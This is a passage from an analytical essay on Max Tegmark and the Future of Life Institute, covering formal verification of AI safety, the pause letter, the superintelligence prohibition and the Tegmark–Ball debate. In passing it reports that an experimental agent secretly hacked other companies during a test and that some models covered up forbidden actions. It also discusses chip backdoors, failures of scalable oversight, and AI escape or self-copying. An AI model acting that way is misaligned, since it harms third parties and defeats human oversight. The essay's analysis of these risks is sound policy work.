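Such gaps are common in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful answers in their benchmark and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In those cases, the proofs were valid but applied to a different task from the one intended.

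In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap when they used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method of producing verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers to a standard set of coding exercises. Of those, only 1.9% had a guarantee tied to a separately written specification, and almost 95% had no formal guarantee about their output. Dafny had checked other properties, such as whether the program would finish. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, since the method's example prompt contained no guarantee about output either, and a useful guarantee can appear inside the program without referring to a separate specification.

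Their results with their own system are harder to dismiss, because it required every verified program to refer to a separate specification, yet between 11% and 15% of those programs still failed hidden tests. In one illustration, which closely resembles the sorting example, a program is supposed to return the largest number in [5, 3, 7], but the specification requires only a non-negative number, so the program can return 0.

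Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports it.

### Specifying "does no harm"

Anyone who spots the gap in the sorting specification can fix it, because sorting has an exact definition. Nobody has defined harm as exactly. To write a specification for "does no harm", people would have to decide which outcomes count, how far into the future to look and how much risk is acceptable. They would also need a model of the world good enough to predict what an action will do. If any of this is missing or wrong, an AI system could do something terrible and still have a valid proof of safety.

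The model of the world is a problem even for fairly simple machines, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of a device, and the real device may differ from it. Such a proof may therefore not make harm impossible "according to the laws of physics", as Tegmark wanted in the 2023 talk. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a tiny capacitor that attackers can hide in a chip. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a back door, and a proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover it. They list provably secure hardware and tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

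Similar doubts predate the paper. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. That seems a minor worry for most machines, but the lack of a usable model of biology or human behaviour is much more serious.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, focuses on biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesis machines should refuse to work without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what all the DNA in humans is. He supports formal verification as one safety method among others, but thinks several papers claim too much for it.

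Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored. The paper describes a wider family of approaches in which developers prove a system safe relative to an explicit model of the world. He thinks this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather study particular threats directly.

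Tegmark and Omohundro had anticipated part of this. In their paper, they argued that work on provable safety needn't wait until someone can specify "Don't harm humans", because there are big gains to be had from things that are easy to specify. Their main example is computer security, where a specification might be that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In a later online discussion, Omohundro similarly described the goal as designing infrastructure that a specified class of adversaries provably couldn't break, for instance by making it leak cryptographic keys. Proven protections for AI hardware would let people limit how much computing power an AI system has and whether it can copy itself.

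This is a persuasive defence of a smaller proposal. Secure computers would make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous AI system and for the system to escape. But the paper also raises the prospect of an AGI that provably never lies or invents bioweapons, and nobody has a specification for those properties. Even on a secure computer, an AI system could get valid credentials by persuading an employee to hand them over. Proving that a program is safe from hackers also doesn't show that it can't harm other computers, whose flaws the prover may not know.

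Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental. He reports that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system verify the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Tegmark and Omohundro don't need to verify every possible program, which makes this less of an obstacle for them. They can reject any program that comes without a proof, although they might end up rejecting most of the useful ones.

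### Can anyone get the knowledge out?

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model has billions of internal numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". Their plan therefore depends on extracting what the networks have learned, and recent evidence is much less encouraging for extraction than for proofs.

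In 2023 they were impressed by how fast mechanistic interpretability was moving, and claimed that it had made more fundamental progress in a year than all of traditional neuroscience. Two leading teams have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can make measurable progress on (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

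The change doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons include other urgent work, such as investigating models that have tried to cover up forbidden actions and monitoring models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But he also reports that it has been difficult to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms. A partial account can be enough to catch a model misbehaving, but replacing the model with ordinary code that does everything it did would require a complete one.

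Tegmark's 2025 talk relies more on the other route, in which an AI writes down what it knows. He said that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into programs. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at turning their knowledge into provably safe code. If he is right, smarter AI could be easier to control in this respect. But cats and people are weak evidence of a trend, and even very intelligent people can't explain how they recognise a face.

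The vericoding results don't test the conjecture either, because every task begins with a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro name translation, image generation and conversation as areas where machine learning beats anything people know how to program. Nobody can state exactly what makes a translation good, so even if an AI extracted its translation skill as readable code, there would be no adequate specification to prove the code against.

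Tegmark answers that people don't need to deploy the most powerful networks. He thinks controllable tools could help cure cancer and send people to the stars, if developers take the time to build them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would last. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the things it does best, and he points out that someone can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. Companies that deploy their networks directly would then have an advantage over those that wait for verified code, unless a rule such as FLI's proposed prohibition on superintelligence applied to all of them.

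## Slowing the race to AGI, and how far Tegmark speaks for the institute

Tegmark called for rules binding every AI company some time before he asked any of them to slow down. In the January 2021 Future of Life Institute round-up, Lucas Perry asked his colleagues what was needed for existential safety in the new year. Tegmark answered that the world was going backwards, so the first step was to stop things getting worse, and he named two areas of decline.

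One was the political power of the big technology companies, which he said had more lobbyists in Washington and Brussels than anyone else. He wanted AI policy to come from governments that cared about their democracies, not from those lobbyists. The other was the relationship between the United States and China, which he thought had been fairly harmonious from Nixon's visit in the 1970s until 2020, when it became dramatically worse. He said politicians were wrong to see it as a zero-sum game, because once technology is powerful enough, "we either win together or we all lose together".

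Some people told him this was a dream because countries have different goals. He replied that nearly every country had adopted the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending extreme poverty and stabilising the climate. That shows less than he hoped, because governments can easily adopt goals, and two countries can agree on all of them while competing fiercely to lead in AI.

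He talked about steering AI towards shared goals, and didn't ask for it to advance more slowly. He thought that people who harnessed it fully could cure every disease.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

By March 2023 Tegmark wanted the companies to pause. In the pause letter, which he organised, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to the Guardian report in Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*.

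Under the pause the letter proposed, developers could have kept working on smaller models and on making existing ones safer. The Lever Time podcast greatly overstated the proposal when it interviewed Tegmark as FLI's president, describing the letter as a call to pause "all AI experimentation".

No leading company halted its training. In October 2023 Tegmark told the Guardian that there was "a race to the bottom that must be stopped", and that safety standards would turn it into a race to the top. In January 2021 he had worried about companies that help to write their own rules and about countries that think only one of them can win. These had become a single worry, because both lead to a race in which nobody wants to be the one who slows down.

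FLI's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause, the prohibition has no set length and could last for decades or for ever. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree, or how to measure what the public wants. The prohibition is also narrower than the pause, since a company could train a model far beyond GPT-4 as long as the result wasn't superintelligent.

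### The case for stopping

Tegmark defended the statement in late 2025 against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They debated on *Doom Debates*, a show not connected to FLI, and its host published the transcript (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

Tegmark thinks people are closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than to knowing how to control it, so if development simply continues, the uncontrolled version will come first. He put the chance of losing control at over 90% if there is no regulation. He based this partly on a paper he wrote with three MIT students about a popular plan in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, step by step. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, the supervision failed 92% of the time. That calculation covers only one method of control, so it can't give the odds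 for every method or combination of methods. But his argument depends only on superintelligence arriving before a way to control it, not on the exact odds, and Ball offered no method of control that would reverse that order.

Tegmark said competition keeps AI companies from stopping even when their leaders see the danger. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of a 15% to 25% risk, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said things could end very badly for everyone. Tegmark argued that a company that stopped would hand the lead to another, so only a rule that applies to all of them would help.

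The conclusion also depends on delay doing little harm. Tegmark would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than dangerously in three, and he thinks people can get most of the benefits in the meantime from controllable tools, such as programs that drive cars or predict how proteins fold. Emilia Javorsky, one of his FLI colleagues in the 2021 round-up, unintentionally supported his case in a March 2026 episode in the Future of Life Institute feed. She argued that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures for cancer more than a shortage of intelligence does. If she is right, delaying superintelligence would harm patients less than the companies suggest, but Tegmark's own hopes for what AI can do about disease would also be too high.

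### Dean Ball's objections

Ball's main complaint was that the idea of a ban is "nebulous". A law would have to define superintelligence, and he expected any workable definition to cover things people want. He imagined a model that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and outperformed every human lawyer and programmer, and he saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make his example look more plausible. They also support him on one point, because they show that a system can prove major theorems without seizing power.

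Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to demonstrate to an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that approves medicines, that a powerful system won't cause harms the law specifies, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

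This answers the problem of definition well, but it changes the proposal. Under a licensing system, one company with convincing evidence could go ahead while most scientists remained doubtful, and the public would have no separate say. Ball noticed the shift and remarked at the end that Tegmark hadn't spent much time defending the ban itself. Tegmark had said the statement was vague on purpose. He compared it to laws against child pornography, which people agreed were needed before anyone settled the exact ages and definitions, and he wanted the same kind of agreement about superintelligence before a law was drafted. That is a sensible way to run a campaign, but it means that people who signed the statement may support quite different laws.

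Ball also doubted that the licensing system would work. Aviation regulators check a plane's parts against detailed standards that engineers developed through experience, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has such standards for a general-purpose AI system, and anyone trying to write a formal specification for "does no harm" faces the same difficulty. He expected the regulator's role to expand until it was blocking useful models because they threatened somebody's work. He said that the Supreme Court, if asked, might vote unanimously that a future GPT-7 would not take over the world, while a panel that included union representatives might reject the same model over jobs.

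Tegmark agreed that the signatories had many different motives. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about losing control, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried about workers living on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. That breadth helps politically, but it also makes Ball's worry more plausible, because each group would want its own concern on the regulator's list. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Starting there would avoid most of Ball's problem if legislators could be trusted not to add more requirements.

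Tegmark had a harder time with the question of experiments. Ball argued that speculation can't establish whether superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it in a restricted setting. If a ban lets only one approved group do this, he said, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball feared the tyranny that could result more than he feared losing to China. Tegmark compared AI to biology, where researchers who work on dangerous viruses need special facilities and prior approval, and asked why AI systems that improve themselves should face no such rules. The comparison shows that a society can restrict experiments without ending them, but it leaves open who would get the permits. A statement that prohibits "development" also leaves little room for the experiments that might produce the scientific consensus it requires.

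Ball would rather let people use the technology, compensate those it harms through the courts and base standards on experience. He conceded that the courts can't do much about a disaster that costs more than a company owns. "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people well below 1%, and he doubted that any big company would release a model that seemed capable of it.

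In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had secretly hacked into several other companies during what was supposed to be a controlled test, as Democracy Now reported when it interviewed Tegmark on 30 July. The incident exposed a weakness in both men's positions. A company's good judgment about releases can't prevent damage that a system does before release, and neither can an approval that companies need only when they launch a product. Tegmark's FDA for AI would also have to control testing, as the real FDA controls trials on people.

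On China, Ball said that deliberately slowing down while others didn't would be very damaging, and he doubted that governments would cooperate on a ban. Tegmark answered that countries are racing for economic and military dominance, which they can win with controllable tools, while companies are in a separate "suicide race" to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He didn't think the Chinese Communist Party would let a Chinese company build something that might overthrow the party. As evidence, he cited Elon Musk's account of warning senior officials of this risk in spring 2023 and seeing "a lot of long faces". Tegmark said China introduced AI regulations within a month, but the timing doesn't show that Musk's warning prompted them.

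The party's interest in control is a better argument than the story. It suggests China might accept a limit. But a government that fears an uncontrollable AI may still try to build one if it thinks its own engineers can control it, or the Americans are about to succeed. Tegmark's position had also shifted somewhat. In January 2021 he objected to Americans and Chinese seeing each other as rivals in a zero-sum game, but by 2025 he was content for them to race for dominance as long as they did it with tools.

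### Can a company stop on its own?

OpenAI has twice paused some of its AI work for short periods. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). It didn't wait for its competitors either time, so if Tegmark's claim is that competition makes stopping impossible, it is false.

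Competition may still prevent a company from stopping alone for long. OpenAI stopped for days, to repair its own containment, and then resumed. The pause letter asked for six months, and the statement might require many years. A company that stopped alone for that long would lose customers, staff and investors to those that hadn't, though no company has tried it. The pauses do show that companies have more freedom than they admit when they blame the race, and that a halt of a week or two is an ordinary management decision.

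Some evidence also supports Tegmark. In a March 2026 commentary for Fortune, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that Anthropic had dropped a safety commitment because others were racing ahead. Krueger isn't neutral, since he campaigns for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, but he doesn't accept competition as an excuse. He and other protesters want Anthropic to promise to stop if the others do. A company would give up almost nothing by promising this while its rivals refused, and if every company made the promise, they would all stop, provided they could check on one another.

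By the end of July, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems, according to Democracy Now. People inside the companies were asking a government for something their employers could in principle have agreed on among themselves, which suggests that they didn't expect the companies to do so.

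### Tegmark's views, FLI's positions and the guests' opinions

A statement on the podcast may match a published FLI position, or it may be only the opinion of Tegmark or a guest. The prohibition on superintelligence is an institutional position because FLI issued it under its own name. Tegmark's estimate of a 90% chance of losing control is his own, as is his demand for a machine-checked proof of safety. That demand is stricter than FLI's statement, which requires scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, and they might agree on the basis of other evidence.

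The distinction matters even when every speaker works for FLI, as in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's January 2021 episode. Perry introduced the episode as the institute's review of the past year and its hopes for the next, but he put the same three questions to his colleagues separately, and they gave different answers. Tegmark wanted governments to take AI policy back from lobbyists. Jared Brown wanted FLI to help NIST, an American standards agency, with a framework that companies would follow voluntarily. Anthony Aguirre, asked what 2021 needed, talked about planning for unlikely disasters and improving the supply of trustworthy news.

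When asked about the lessons of 2020, Tucker Davey was the most critical of his own field. He said that much of the apparent progress in AI safety might be false because of "ethics-washing", in which companies use ethics boards and similar gestures to look responsible. He wanted allies in the big technology companies, but he also wanted journalists to show how far those companies had infiltrated safety and ethics boards. Tegmark was also suspicious of corporate money, but he didn't say that the field's progress was false, so Davey's remark can't be taken as FLI's verdict on AI safety.

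Brown reported one institutional position in that episode. FLI had sent the European Union written comments on its plans to regulate AI, asking among other things how regulators would deal with systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Those comments are on FLI's website, so a reader can cite them directly.

Since then, Aguirre has usually presented the institute's programme on the podcast. In March 2025 he discussed his essay *Keep the Future Human*, and on 11 May 2026 he returned for an episode listed as "Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements", which covers the race for superintelligence, guardrails, verification and international cooperation. He is the institute's chief executive, and his theme matches its home page, which has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and links to a Pro-Human AI Declaration. His words on that subject are therefore better evidence of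 policy than Tegmark's remarks to Ball. Even he may be speaking for himself on newer questions, such as his case against legal rights for AI in the institute's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, from 2 December 2026.

Guests who agree with FLI are the easiest to mistake for its representatives. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the podcast in 2025 that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argued for a global ban in 2026. Connor Leahy also discussed a legal ban in FLI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms* on 25 November 2026. All three come close to FLI's conclusion, but FLI has committed itself only to the prohibition and its two conditions, not to all of their arguments for a ban.

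Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, was a guest in 2025, so an invitation isn't an endorsement. That doesn't make the podcast neutral. The Future of Life Institute podcast site promises "nuanced discussions" with leading researchers, philosophers and experts, but somebody chooses them, and nearly every episode from October to early December 2026 was about a danger of AI. The choice of guests shows what FLI wants its listeners to think about, though it is weaker evidence of the institute's position than a published text.

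Tegmark returned to the Future of Life Institute Podcast on 13 November 2026 in *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*, his first confirmed appearance as an interview guest since the grants announcement of October 2021. The show notes call him a professor and co-founder but don't mention the presidency. Because the notes are short, the omission isn't evidence that he has given it up. The institute's staff page is a better source for his current title.

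He had been making much the same case elsewhere that autumn. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reported on 25 October that he had told Brian Keating in an interview that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species, because it could maintain and copy itself. He compared humans to ants, which people don't hate but destroy when they get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, he said, they might treat residents who resisted as an obstacle. A few days later, an Italian headline in Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported him calling Musk and Altman prisoners of the same race, though these may not be his exact words.

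The November episode lasts an hour and a half and ranges from AI-run criminal cartels to state lawsuits against technology companies. It ends with a chapter on the "pro-human movement" and its demand for enforceable safety standards. In that chapter Tegmark describes a campaign that FLI runs, and readers can compare his account with the Declaration. He speaks for himself when he forecasts AI-run cartels.
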